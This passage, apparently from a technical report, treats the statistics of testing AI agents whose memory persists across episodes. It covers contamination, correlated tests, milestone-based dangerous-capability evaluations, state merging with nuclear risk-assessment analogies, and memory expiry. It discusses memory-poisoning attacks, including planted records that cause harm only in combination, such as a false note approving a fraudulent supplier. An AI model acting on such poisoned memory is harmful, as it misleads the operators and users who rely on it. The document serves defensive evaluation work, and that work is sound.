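To apply this to an agent, suppose that its hazard starts at 0.001 and rises by 0.004 for every 1,000 episodes of accumulated memory. The operator deletes memory every 1,000 episodes. The table shows the agent's condition just after the tenth deletion.

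| What each deletion removes | Virtual age in episodes | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0.001 |
| Half of everything still stored | about 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Half of what the agent stored since the last deletion | 5,000 | 0.021 |
| Nothing relevant | 10,000 | 0.041 |

Both middle rows describe deletions that remove half of something, but the hazard levels off only if the operator reviews the whole memory each time. If the operator reviews only recent entries, old material keeps accumulating.

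Lindqvist notes that virtual age is useful only when the hazard changes with age, since otherwise lowering the age has no effect. Maintenance records also rarely show exactly what each repair did, which makes the models hard to fit. Agent operators could avoid this problem by logging what each deletion removed.

In a trend-renewal process, the repaired part is as good as new but the rest of the machine keeps wearing out. Lindqvist's example is a tractor whose owner replaces the engine whenever it fails. The ageing tractor puts more strain on each new engine, so replacements become more frequent. If Λ(t) is the total wear up to time t and failures occur at times T₁, T₂, …, then in the model Λ(T₁), Λ(T₂), … form a renewal process. For an agent, the engine could be a memory that the operator wipes after every harm, and the tractor could be a workspace that keeps filling with files.

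An operator can look for such wear by checking whether the gaps between harms get shorter over successive cycles. Lindqvist cites Ascher and Feingold's warning that treating such gaps as independent and identically distributed can lead to very wrong conclusions if they have a trend. A slight trend is easy to miss. The original analysis of data on air conditioners in 17 Boeing aircraft showed no significant trend within individual aircraft, but Lindqvist found a slight increase in the failure rate using a model that allows for differences between aircraft. After only a few cycles, the lack of a visible trend is therefore weak evidence that a reset removes everything relevant. Shorter gaps can also have other causes, such as more frequent attacks.

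### An experiment with hourly resets

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose resets erased only part of their state. They put 13 agents, each based on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. Every hour, each agent restarted with an empty context and its island returned to its original condition, but the agent kept its workspace, including its notes and any programs it had written. The notes grew at a roughly constant rate, and agents rarely deleted anything.

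The hourly resets were not renewal points. One agent had falsely recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. The note survived the resets, and the agent built poorly in later tests. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of the belief, the agent's score for building a tall tower rose significantly. Another agent had recorded that it could not place a rock, then tried again from a greater height and succeeded. False notes can be corrected without a reset, but in this case it happened by chance.

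The experiment also gives some idea of what an agent loses when its notes are fully deleted. After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four building and throwing tasks and compared them with new agents that had no notes. In an hour, experienced agents moved an average of 10.3 objects to the island's highest point, while new agents moved 3.5. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the 13 new ones. At building a single tall tower, the groups did about equally well, and two experienced agents did worse than every new one.

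Deleting selected notes can also worsen an agent's performance. When Cloos and colleagues erased one agent's notes on making extra blocks, its average number of towers fell from six to two, while its other scores did not change. Another agent had recorded a technique for throwing blocks while jumping. Without those notes, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block to the highest point, but it moved more objects there because it went back to a slower, more reliable method. The same notes helped with one task and hindered another, so an operator cannot always classify a note as good or bad.

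These were harmless games, and the researchers chose which agents' notes to edit, so the results don't show how often deletion would prevent harm in real work. They support counting lost knowledge as part of the total loss from a deletion. In the formula above, quadrupling that total doubles the best interval between deletions. An operator might do better by keeping checked notes and deleting the rest, or by using a memory design that limits how long entries last.

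Deletion can also make an agent less safe by removing safety restrictions kept in its notes. Testing standby equipment can similarly do harm, and slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list new defects and incorrect restoration to service among the harmful effects. After a wipe, the operator should put back any safety restrictions that were deleted.

### Effects that no memory reset undoes

Cloos and colleagues could restore the island every hour because it was a simulation. For an agent at work, the outside effects described earlier survive a deletion, and some of them can contaminate the next cycle:

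- Sent messages: the recipient keeps the message and may act on it. A reply that quotes it can bring the same false information back into the agent's memory.
- Changed code: other people may have built on the change, so restoring an old version could break their work. If the change stays, the agent may read it later and treat it as correct.
- Granted access: a permission lasts until someone revokes it, and an outsider may already have used it to copy data.

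To make the deletion a renewal point, the operator has to deal with these effects separately, for example by correcting the message, reviewing the code and revoking the access. Data that an outsider has already copied cannot be taken back, but it prevents renewal only if it could help a later attack.

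## Testing when each episode inherits the last

Giving the agent an empty memory for every test amounts to a full reset before each episode. The tests are then independent, but they measure only how the agent behaves before it has accumulated any memory. In the running example, clean episodes never cause harm, so 3,000 tests with fresh memory are certain to pass, and the rule of three gives an apparent upper bound of 0.001 on the harm rate. If contamination never clears, the agent's long-run harm rate is 0.1, a hundred times that bound. Running more of these tests would lower the bound without changing the true rate.

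With the usual clearing, the long-run rate is 0.00099 and the bound holds, but only by luck, because both agents pass the same tests.

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing with randomly produced cases that have the same probabilities as in actual use. For an agent with memory, a case is a task plus the stored state the agent brings to it. A tester can draw the tasks from real use and still use the wrong stored state in every case.

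### What consecutive episodes are worth

The obvious alternative is to let one agent keep its memory and watch it for 3,000 consecutive episodes. These outcomes are correlated, so they contain less information than 3,000 independent ones. The autocorrelation at lag k, written ρ_k, is the correlation between outcomes k episodes apart. In a sequence of n episodes there are n − k such pairs, and adding up their contributions to the variance of the average gives

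variance of the estimated rate = (p(1 − p)/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ_k],

where p is the average rate and the sum runs over lags from 1 to n − 1. The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent episodes. The part inside them is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would estimate the rate equally well. In a long sequence, k/n is small for every lag that matters, and the design effect is close to 1 + 2 Σ ρ_k.

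In the running example, episodes are correlated only through the memory's condition, and the correlation is multiplied by 1 − 0.0001 − 0.01 = 0.9899 with each additional episode between them. The autocorrelation at lag k is about 0.099 × 0.9899^k. These values add up to 9.7, so the design effect is about 20.4, and 3,000 consecutive episodes give about as much information as 147 independent ones. The standard error of the estimated rate is then about 0.0026, more than twice the rate.

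The design effect is about twice the average cluster size of 10.9 because clusters vary in size, and an occasional large cluster distorts the estimate more than several small ones.

A test that finds no harm needs separate treatment. Under independence, an agent with a harm rate of 0.00099 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without harm. In the running example, an agent that has been in use for a long time has a 75% chance of doing so. Applying the rule of three to 147 episodes gives an upper bound of 2% on the harm rate. This is somewhat too cautious, because the chance of seeing no harm depends on the number of clusters, not on how much their sizes vary. Allowing for that lowers the bound to about 1%, which is ten times the bound for independent tests.

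Both corrections require knowing how strongly harms cluster. A tester who has seen no harm cannot estimate this from the results, because a record of 3,000 identical outcomes has no autocorrelation to measure. The estimate must come from another source, such as an agent that the tester deliberately contaminated.

### A measurement across agent missions

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured the design effect in real agent runs. Their main subject is dependence between agents that work on the same mission. They ran 30,820 retail and financial missions, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist, and scored them with fixed code instead of an AI judge. When two copies of one model worked in sequence, they failed on 39% and 37% of missions. Both failed on 36% of missions, compared with the roughly 15% expected if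 their failures had been independent.

The confidence intervals for these results assume that one mission does not affect the next. To check this, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated the autocorrelation of failures, in the order they occurred, for 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition. The largest value at lag 1 was 0.055. The largest design effect, calculated from the first ten lags, was 1.15. Many combinations had a design effect below 1, a sign of slightly negative dependence.

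Even assuming a design effect of 1.5 made little difference to the conclusions. The certifiable reliability fell by at most 2.7 percentage points, in a condition with 717 missions, and by less than 0.4 points in conditions with 6,000.

These results are good evidence that separate missions can be nearly independent, but we can learn little from them about agents with memory, because Bhardwaj and colleagues describe no memory passed from one mission to the next. Each call produced at most 160 tokens of output, and a fixed calculation on each mission's identifier determined its task. The whole campaign took about four hours on a single day, so slow changes had no time to appear.

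If a tester borrowed the method for an agent with memory, ten lags might also be too few. In the running example, contamination lasts 100 episodes on average, and it takes about 227 lags to capture 90% of the total autocorrelation. The first ten lags give a design effect of 2.9 instead of 20.

Weak dependence can be even harder to see. Suppose the autocorrelation starts at 0.0075 and fades over about 1,000 episodes. The design effect calculated from the first ten lags is 1.15, the same as the largest value Bhardwaj and colleagues found, but in a long enough sequence the full design effect is about 16. With 6,000 episodes, chance alone produces autocorrelations of about 0.013 at any single lag, so a value of 0.0075 would not stand out.

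The tester can avoid choosing a number of lags by comparing long blocks of episodes. The tester divides the log into blocks, calculates the harm rate in each, and compares the variance between blocks with the variance expected under independence. The ratio of the observed variance to the expected one estimates the design effect, provided that the blocks are much longer than a typical contamination. In the running example, blocks of 100 episodes would give a ratio of about 8 on average, and blocks of 1,000 about 18.5. However, the tester needs many blocks that contain harm, so at one contamination per 10,000 episodes the log must be very long.

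### Confidence without assuming independence

Software runs can depend on each other because of the damaged internal state mentioned earlier, or because the program's environment becomes steadily more demanding. Strigini gave both reasons in a 1996 analysis, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

Salako and Zhao developed a method for an assessor who thinks that tests are probably independent but isn't certain. They use a version of the two-state chain described earlier, with x as the overall probability that a test fails and λ as the probability that a failure is followed by another. The probability that all n tests succeed is

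(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1).

If the tests are independent, λ equals x and this expression reduces to (1 − x)^n, which shrinks with every additional test. If λ is 1, the expression equals 1 − x however many tests there are. The system either passes every test or fails every test, so the first result determines all the others.

Salako and Zhao use an approach called conservative Bayesian inference. Before testing, the assessor states how likely each failure rate is and how likely the tests are to be positively or negatively correlated. Many detailed sets of beliefs are compatible with these statements. Salako and Zhao prove which set gives the least confidence that the failure rate is below the required bound, and they report that level of confidence.

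One analysis of correlated test results considered a bound of one failure in 10,000 demands, a target used for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. It considered three assessors who were between 60% and 83% confident in the bound before testing and who assigned a 5% probability each to positive and negative correlation between test results. As tests without failure accumulated, their confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero, whereas under independence it would have approached certainty. Any possibility of positive correlation eventually led to this fall, but the possibility of negative correlation had no visible effect.

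A simplified example shows why more successes can reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether an agent's harm rate is below 0.001 and considers three possibilities:

- The rate is 0.0001 and tests are independent (90% likely).
- The rate is 0.01 and tests are independent (9% likely).
- The rate is 0.01 and tests are perfectly correlated, so there is a 99% chance that all of them are harmless (1% likely).

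| Harmless tests so far | Confidence that the rate is below 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 500 | 98.8% |
| 3,000 | 98.5% |
| 30,000 | 82% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% |

A few hundred clean tests nearly rule out the independent agent with the high rate. Further clean tests cannot weaken the third possibility, because a perfectly correlated series has a 99% chance of passing however long it is. They do weaken the first, because an agent with a rate of 0.0001 should cause about ten harms in 100,000 tests. A clean record therefore eventually suggests that something is wrong with the tests.

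*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends the method to tests with some failures, and finds cases where a few failures would make the assessor more confident than no failures would. Isolated failures are evidence that the tests can detect a fault and that failures do not come in clusters.

The fall in confidence towards zero depends on assuming that the failure rate cannot be exactly zero. In the simplified example, if 10 of the 90 percentage points were assigned to the possibility that the agent never causes harm, confidence would never fall below about 90%. Salako and Zhao report that preliminary results that include this possibility agree much better with the results for independent tests. Including it seems reasonable for simple software that may contain no faults, but is harder to defend for an agent that reads documents from strangers.

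The method's drawback is that the assessor has to put numbers on doubts that may be little more than guesses, and testing alone cannot then remove those doubts. Salako and Zhao say that an assessor in this position should check whether the tests are easier than real use or miss failures. Tests with an empty memory are a clear example of the first problem.

The model also assumes that the failure rate and the dependence stay the same throughout. In it, the chance of failure depends on the last outcome, so it has the weakness described earlier for such chains. With the exact values from the running example, it gives a 7% chance of 3,000 harmless episodes in a row, when the real chance is 75%. The conservative result is safer than this suggests, because it also considers perfect correlation. No process with a constant failure rate x can have more than a 1 − x chance of passing every test, whether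 or not it has a hidden state.

### Evidence for a task with several steps

Safety evaluators often divide a dangerous task into milestones and test the agent on each one from a prepared starting point. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) provides certificates for the case where the agent fails every test. These put an upper limit on the probability that the agent completes the whole task within a given number of attempts, each being one try at one milestone.

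The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it has to pass all k milestones in a row. If it keeps its progress, it only has to pass each milestone once. Let p be a small probability of success at each milestone and B the number of attempts. The chance of completing the task is at most

- (B − k + 1) × p^k if every failure erases all progress
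- [B! / (k!(B − k)!)] × p^k if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

These formulas count the possible positions of the successful attempts. With four milestones, p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the limit is about one in 10 billion with full reset. With retained progress, it is about four in a million, or about 40,000 times as high.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tests at each of four milestones. If the success probability were 8.8% at every milestone, forty failures in a row would have a 2.5% chance, so 8.8% at each is the worst case compatible with the record at 97.5% confidence. In that case, with full reset, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, since (169 − 3) × 0.088^4 is just under 0.01. A more exact computer calculation extends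 this to 185 attempts. If progress is retained, the chance stays below 1% for at most ten attempts.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To keep the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed tests with full reset and about 16 million with retained progress. Stored state is one way an agent can retain progress. An evaluator who tests an agent without memory and assumes full reset could therefore greatly overstate how many attempts are safe once the agent has memory.

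The certificates depend on conditions that the tests do not check: the agent must have no other route to the goal, it must not skip milestones, and its chance of success at each milestone must never exceed its chance in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between the prepared states and real use the transport assumption, and say the evaluation does not test it.

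An agent with persistent memory can easily violate the condition on its chance of success, for example by recording why an attempt failed and doing better next time. In the running example, the chance of harm is zero when an episode starts from a prepared clean state and 0.1 after contamination, so tests from the clean state do not give a valid upper bound on the chance of harm in later episodes.

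A cap on the average chance of success does not rule out a much higher chance of repeated success than independent attempts would give. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden condition that is present with probability r. Every attempt succeeds if it is present, and every attempt fails if it is absent. If r is 1%, multiplying the success rates from single tests gives an agent a 0.01% chance of passing two milestones in two attempts, but the real chance is 1%. A contaminated memory that survives from one milestone to the next could be such a condition.

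### Failures that no test has shown yet

Developers can fix the failures they find, so they may care most about the kinds they have not seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates, after every test, an upper limit on the probability that the next session will show a new kind of failure. Developers can check the limit as often as they like and stop testing when it is low enough, and the statistical guarantee still holds.

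Li and colleagues tried the method on sessions in which coding agents worked on public software projects. They sorted the failures into 538 kinds, then drew sessions at random, with replacement, from a set of 4,961. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%.

The method assumes that every test is drawn independently from the same distribution of tasks and that the system does not change. Under these assumptions, the probability of an unseen kind of failure can only fall, because each new kind found leaves fewer to discover. Li and colleagues point out that the problem would be hopeless if this probability could change arbitrarily, because past tests would provide no information about the next one.

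Persistent state breaks this assumption because contamination can make a new kind of failure more likely even when the tasks and the model stay the same. The experiment could not reveal this problem, since drawing sessions at random removes any effect of one session on the next.

Li and colleagues offer an extension for tests whose mix of cases differs from real use. It requires the developer to know how much more common each case will be in use than in the tests, and this ratio must have an upper limit. If real use will include six-month-old memories and the tests contain none, the ratio is infinite.

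The method would work if the developer counted each cycle between renewal points as one test. The limit would then apply to the chance of a new kind of failure in the next cycle. But if the developer needed about 3,000 cycles and each lasted 1,000 episodes, the test would take about three million episodes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also have a certificate that does not require independence and that a developer can check after every mission. It tests the hypothesis that the chance of success, given whatever has happened before, never exceeds some level, such as 99%. With the boldest setting, about 300 successes in a row are enough to reject this hypothesis at 95% confidence. For an agent with memory, however, the rejection establishes only that its chance of success was above 99% at some point. A clean agent in the running example would earn the certificate and could become contaminated the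 next day. Later failures do not cancel the certificate. When Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their software, they followed a certified process through 340 consecutive failures, and the certificate remained in force, as it mathematically must.

### Four ways to spend a test budget

A tester who cannot assume independence has to choose which histories to observe. Suppose the tester can run 3,000 episodes, every agent starts clean, and contamination in the running example never clears. The table shows the chance that the test reveals any harm.

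| Division of the 3,000 episodes | Chance of seeing any harm |
|---|---|
| 3,000 agents, one episode each | 0% |
| 300 agents, ten episodes each | 10% |
| 30 agents, 100 episodes each | 24% |
| Three agents, 1,000 episodes each | 26% |
| One agent, 3,000 episodes | 26% |

A tester can measure the chance of harm with an empty memory by running many fresh agents for one episode each. If the tester inspects each memory afterwards, the same test can measure the chance of contamination per episode. Without inspection, the tester would miss a contaminated memory, because the test ends before the agent uses it. Even with inspection, if one episode in 10,000 contaminates the memory, 3,000 episodes would produce 0.3 contaminations on average, so the tester would most likely find none.

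Testers can use a few long sequences to measure how many harms occur over a given length of use and how they cluster. In the running example, sequences of 100 episodes reveal harm almost as often as longer ones, because harm usually follows contamination within about ten episodes. If the trigger came once a year, short sequences would miss it. Long sequences can also underestimate the long-run rate. Over 3,000 episodes the average rate is about 0.014, well below the eventual 0.1, because the agent is clean for most of the test.

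Separate sequences are independent, so the tester can apply the rule of three to whole sequences. If 30 sequences of 1,000 episodes each produce no harm, the rule bounds the chance of harm in such a sequence at about 10%. This bound requires no assumption about what happens inside a sequence, but it takes 30,000 episodes to establish and covers only the first 1,000 episodes after a complete reset.

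**Snapshots at several memory ages** measure the hazard directly. The tester copies agents whose memories differ in age, gives the copies the same tasks and prevents them from saving anything, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. In the running example, when memory is not cleared, the hazard is 0.001 after 100 episodes, 0.0095 after 1,000 and 0.063 after 10,000.

The number of agents matters more than the number of tasks per agent. Suppose the tester runs 3,000 tasks on memories that are 1,000 episodes old. Running 30 tasks on each of 100 agents is equivalent to about 820 independent tests. Running 300 tasks on each of ten agents is equivalent to only about 106, and there is a 37% chance that all ten memories are clean and every task passes. The tester can use snapshots of agents already in use instead of ageing new ones, but if the operator has withdrawn agents that caused harm, tests on the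 rest will underestimate the risk.

The tester can compare results between agents to find out whether a hazard of 0.0095 comes from a few dangerous memories or a small risk in all of them, which snapshots alone do not show. The tester can estimate the chance of harm in a contaminated episode much faster by contaminating a memory on purpose, since 100 tasks run with that memory should produce about ten harms.

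**Replaying deployment histories** measures how often ordinary work contaminates memory and how often contamination clears. The tester gives a new agent a deployed agent's recorded tasks and documents in their original order, and inspects its memory along the way. If an inspection that catches all contamination finds none in 30,000 replayed episodes from many different users, the chance of contamination is at most about 0.0001 per episode. If the inspection catches only 55% of contaminated memories, the tester needs nearly twice as many episodes for the same bound.

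Replaying one history 100 times shows how much the agent's behaviour varies at random, but it does not give 100 independent histories, because every copy reads the same documents. The recording also cannot respond to the agent. If the new agent sends a different message from the original, the user's recorded reply may no longer make sense, and the rest of the replay becomes less realistic. The recording contains no attacks invented after it was made, so the measured chance of contamination applies to past conditions.

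| Test design | What it identifies | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Many fresh agents | Chance of harm with empty memory and, with inspection, chance of contamination in a first episode | What contaminated memory does later |
| A few long sequences | Number and clustering of harms over the tested length | Risk beyond that length |
| Snapshots at several ages | Hazard at each age | How the memory became contaminated and how long this lasts |
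| Replayed histories | Chances of contamination and clearing in past use | New attacks and users' reactions to a different agent |

None of these designs alone provides every probability in the running example at a reasonable sample size. A tester could estimate the chances of contamination and clearing from replayed histories, and the chance of harm from deliberately contaminated memories. The tester could then combine these estimates in the Markov chain described earlier and check the result against snapshots of agents in use. If the chain gives a hazard of 0.0095 after 1,000 episodes and the snapshots give 0.03, the chain is missing a source of harm or one of its probabilities is wrong.

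## Whether the models stay tractable

The running example describes memory with two states, clean and contaminated. A real memory can hold hundreds of notes, files and permissions, and a chain that tracked each of them would have too many states for an operator to estimate the transition probabilities. A smaller chain is accurate only if the differences it ignores don't affect later risk.

### When an assessor can merge states

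If memory holds 30 items and each is either harmless or harmful, there are 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) combinations. Each extra item doubles the number. A table of the transition probabilities between these combinations would have more than a billion billion entries.

If only the number of harmful items matters, the model needs just 31 states, one for each number from 0 to 30. This requires every harmless item to have the same chance of turning harmful, every harmful item to have the same chance of clearing, and the chance of harm to depend only on how many items are harmful.

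The mathematicians Kemeny and Snell gave the general condition for merging states, which they called lumpability. The assessor sorts the states into groups. The groups form a Markov chain, whatever the starting state, if for any two groups A and B the sum

Σ p_ij over all states j in B

is the same for every state i in A. In other words, every state in a group must have the same total chance of moving to each other group. If harm is a group of its own, every memory in a group must also have the same chance of causing harm in the next episode.

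### Notes that are harmful only together

Memory written in ordinary language can easily violate this condition. Suppose an agent that pays invoices has room for two of these three notes:

- A: "Pay approved suppliers without asking."
- B: "Supplier 40 is approved." This is false, and supplier 40 is a fraud.
- C: "The office closes at five on Fridays."

Note A is a legitimate instruction. If the agent has only note B, it still asks someone before it pays, but if it has both notes, it pays the fraudulent supplier with probability 0.1 per episode. A model that tracks only the number of notes would group all three possible pairs together, although only the pair A and B can cause harm.

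If the three pairs are equally likely and the notes never change, the average chance of harm in the first episode is 3.3%. The chance of harm within 100 episodes is 33%, because two of the three pairs never cause harm, but a Markov chain with a constant 3.3% risk gives 97%. After ten harmless episodes, the chance of harm in the next episode has fallen to 1.5%. The risk therefore depends on how long the agent has been in the group, so the merged model no longer has the Markov property.

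The assessor could instead separate memories that contain the dangerous pair, notes A and B, from all others. Each group would then have the right chance of harm in the next episode. But a memory with only note A becomes dangerous as soon as B is added, while a memory with only note C does not, so no single probability of becoming dangerous applies to the whole safe group. For these notes the model needs four states: neither A nor B, A alone, B alone, and both.

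Thirty notes form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, any of which might be dangerous. Testing each pair ten times would take 4,350 episodes, and the results could change with the task. The attacks Gao studied in *MemPoison* included records that are dangerous in combination, so the problem is not limited to invented examples.

### Dynamic risk assessment in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers faced a similar growth in the number of states when power plants began to replace analogue controls with digital ones. Conventional probabilistic risk assessment uses event trees and fault trees, which mainly record the combinations of failures that cause an accident. Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment also represents the order and timing of failures and how they interact with the physical plant. *A Benchmark Implementation of Two Dynamic Methodologies for the Reliability Modeling*, written for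 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2009, lists conditions under which conventional methods are likely to have significant shortcomings. Two of them are circuits with memory and long delays between a fault and its effect, and both have close parallels in agents with stored state.

Engineers have used several dynamic methods:

- Markov models with cell-to-cell mapping divide a continuous quantity, such as a water level, into ranges called cells. The analyst simulates the plant from sample points in each cell to estimate which cell it will be in one time step later, then combines these probabilities with the failure probabilities of components.
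- Dynamic event trees start from one initial condition and branch whenever a component might change state. With three branches at each of 20 steps, a tree has about 3.5 billion endings.
- Simulation generates random histories of the plant and counts those that end in failure. Its cost depends on how rare the failure is, more than on the number of possible states.

In the 2009 benchmark, researchers applied the first method to a digital controller that maintains the water level in a steam generator. They reduced the number of hardware and software states.

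| Part of the controller | Original states | Merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Main and backup computers | 15 | 3 |
| Main valve controller | 8 | 5 |
| Bypass valve controller | 8 | 5 |
| Pump controller | 8 | 5 |
| Pressure-indicator controller | 6 | 4 |
| Power to the controllers | 2 | 2 |
| All combinations | 92,160 | 3,000 |

The researchers merged states with similar effects on the water level. For example, they merged 15 computer states, which distinguish whether one or both computers are working and whether a failed one can recover, into three based only on whether the output is correct, frozen or arbitrary. The merged states omit differences that affect later failures, so the researchers used failure rates that change over time, calculated from a separate model of all 15 states.

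They also limited the model to 24 hours in three eight-hour steps, started it with the water near its normal level, and did not allow for repair of failed valves and pumps. They warn that a full model covering every starting state may be infeasible for systems with more than several thousand states.

The calculated chance of the water falling too low was about 0.05% per day. Three single failures accounted for 98% of it: a stuck main valve, loss of power to the controllers, and frozen computer output. A much smaller model could have given almost the same total, but the detailed analysis also found that a stuck main valve led to too little water when the reactor's power was rising and too much when it was falling.

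Aldemir, Guarro and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second method, which traces failures backwards from their effects. In *Dynamic reliability modeling of digital instrumentation and control systems*, they report very close consistency between the two methods. Both used the same failure data and many of the same assumptions, so the agreement is a check on the calculations but weak evidence of how often real controllers fail.

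In a parallel study for the NRC, Brookhaven National Laboratory modelled the same type of controller without the physics of the plant. Its analysts simulated the controller's software to find out which sequences of component failures would disable it. The order of failures mattered, so they calculated the probabilities with a Markov model instead of a fault tree. They kept the model manageable by leaving out longer failure sequences once adding them no longer changed the result. Allowing for repair would have made the model much harder to solve, and the same difficulty could arise in modelling an agent whose memory can clear.

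### What regulators and practitioners concluded

The Brookhaven analysts wrote in 2009 that no method for quantifying the reliability of digital systems was mature enough for the NRC to accept. They were unsure whether adding the plant's physics would improve accuracy enough to justify the complexity. The researchers behind the larger benchmark stressed that dynamic methods were never intended for a whole nuclear plant. They recommended using these methods for the few systems that need them and including the results in a conventional assessment. An assessor could similarly model an agent's memory with a Markov chain and include the result in a wider risk assessment.

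Data remain a problem. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reviewed 636 possible digital failures that US operators reported between 1997 and 2023. The cause was unknown for 89% of the hardware-related failures and 61% of the software-related ones. The databases also lacked consistent records of how long or how often the equipment was used, so analysts could not routinely calculate failure rates from them. Reports of agent incidents have the same weakness if they leave out the number of episodes without harm.

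Regulators still have no settled way to review dynamic models. In *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026) count at least eight methods or software tools with published case studies. Some of these studies gave insights that conventional assessments might miss, for example about the role of human actions. But dynamic models produce large amounts of data and do not list the smallest combinations of failures that would cause an accident, which makes it hard to identify the main contributors to risk. Potential applicants and reviewers are unsure what criteria would apply and how long a review would take. The working group is preparing a benchmark exercise on interpreting the results and recommends a pilot review in the longer term.

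### Coarse states and upper bounds

An assessor can use coarse states even when the condition for merging holds only roughly, but the resulting error can be large. Suppose half of all contaminated memories cause harm with probability 0.19 per episode, the other half with probability 0.01, and none are ever cleared. The average is 0.1, as in the running example. A single contaminated state with this average gives a 99% chance of harm within 50 episodes of contamination, while the correct figure is 70%. An operator who relied on the merged model would expect harm to expose almost every contamination in that time, but three in ten would still be hidden.

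Modelers can also simplify by leaving out rare combinations, as the Brookhaven analysts did. If bad records arrive independently and one is present in about 1% of episodes, two are present in only about one episode in 20,000, so a model that allows at most one bad record would be accurate. It would be inaccurate for an agent that copies bad records into new notes, because the first bad record makes a second much more likely.

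Assessors can avoid many of these problems by calculating an upper bound instead of an exact probability. Let q be the highest chance of contamination in any clean episode, whatever the clean memory contains. If clean episodes never cause harm, then

P(at least one harm in n episodes from a clean start) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^n.

The bound treats every contamination as if it caused harm immediately, so the assessor needs no information about triggers, clearing or combinations of bad records. In the running example, it gives 9.5% for 1,000 episodes, close to the exact 8.7%, because contaminated memory usually causes harm before it clears. In the earlier example of a record with an annual trigger, only 2.6% of contaminations lead to harm, so the bound would be nearly 40 times too high.

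Nuclear analysts use a similar approach for combinations of external hazards, such as an earthquake followed by a flood. According to Dang and colleagues, analysts can limit the number of accident sequences they treat in detail by choosing bounding sequences, each a conservative case that covers a whole group. For an agent, the assessor could treat every memory that contains an unchecked document as if it contained the most dangerous one.

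Using upper bounds reduces accuracy, and the loss grows when an assessor multiplies several of them. In the earlier example of the planted document, the chance of harm in the next episode was 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Doubling each factor for safety raises the estimate eightfold, to 4%. The bound above also covers only the chance of a first harm. To bound the number of harms, the assessor still needs to know how long contamination can last.

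### Rare-event simulation

A simulation can keep the full text of each memory because it follows only the histories that occur and doesn't need a table of every possible state. But serious harms are rare, so estimating their probability takes many runs. An assessor needs about 100/p runs to estimate a probability p with a standard error of 10% of p, or 100 million runs if p is one in a million.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making harm more common in the simulation and correcting for the change afterwards. In the running example, the assessor could raise the chance of contamination from 0.0001 to 0.01 per episode. Each run then gets a weight that includes a factor of 0.0001/0.01 for an episode that contaminates the memory and 0.9999/0.99 for each clean episode that does not. The weighted average is still correct for the original probabilities.

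Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged but copies a simulated agent whenever it gets a step closer to harm, and the assessor continues the simulation from each copy. If harm requires three successive steps, each with a 1% chance, its probability is one in a million. In the ideal case, about 90,000 partial runs estimate this probability as accurately as 100 million complete ones. Testers can also use splitting with real agents if they can copy the stored state and everything outside the agent that affects the next step.

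Both methods give up the simple formulas that show how each probability affects the result. They also depend on knowing the likely routes to harm, since a simulation that speeds up one route may rarely visit another. In the nuclear benchmark, the total was stable even though the list of routes was incomplete. The NRC report describes 30 runs of the model with different random values for faulty outputs, and the chance of low water varied by less than 1%. But of the 7,740 distinct failure sequences that led to low water, only 2,626 appeared in all 30 runs, and 576 appeared in just one.

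### Memory that a small model can describe

Developers can also design the memory so that a small model is accurate, for example by making entries expire. If every entry disappears 30 episodes after the agent read its source, nothing older can affect the next episode. With a 0.0001 chance of contamination per episode, memory is contaminated at most about 0.3% of the time, and an agent that completes one episode a day cannot carry a bad record from one annual task to the next. Like the deletions described earlier, expiry removes useful knowledge and safety restrictions unless the developer stores them separately.

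Expiry works only if copying an entry does not reset its expiry date. Experiments by Yang and colleagues showed that agents and their memory systems often create new entries from planted ones, so each new entry would have to inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources.

A developer can also separate the memory into compartments. If 30 items are split into six compartments of five, each compartment has 32 possible combinations, so six small models with a total of 192 states can replace one with 1.07 billion. The number of pairs of items that could be dangerous together falls from 435 to 60. This requires that no episode uses more than one compartment. If the same malicious document might enter several compartments, their risks are not independent, but the assessor can still add the six risks to get an upper bound on the total.

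In its guidance on securing agents, Microsoft recommends isolating memory by user, agent and customer organisation, with access controls that do not depend on the model following a prompt. It acknowledges that this makes the system more complex. Isolation also prevents an agent from using what it learned while working for one client to help another, even when that would be harmless.

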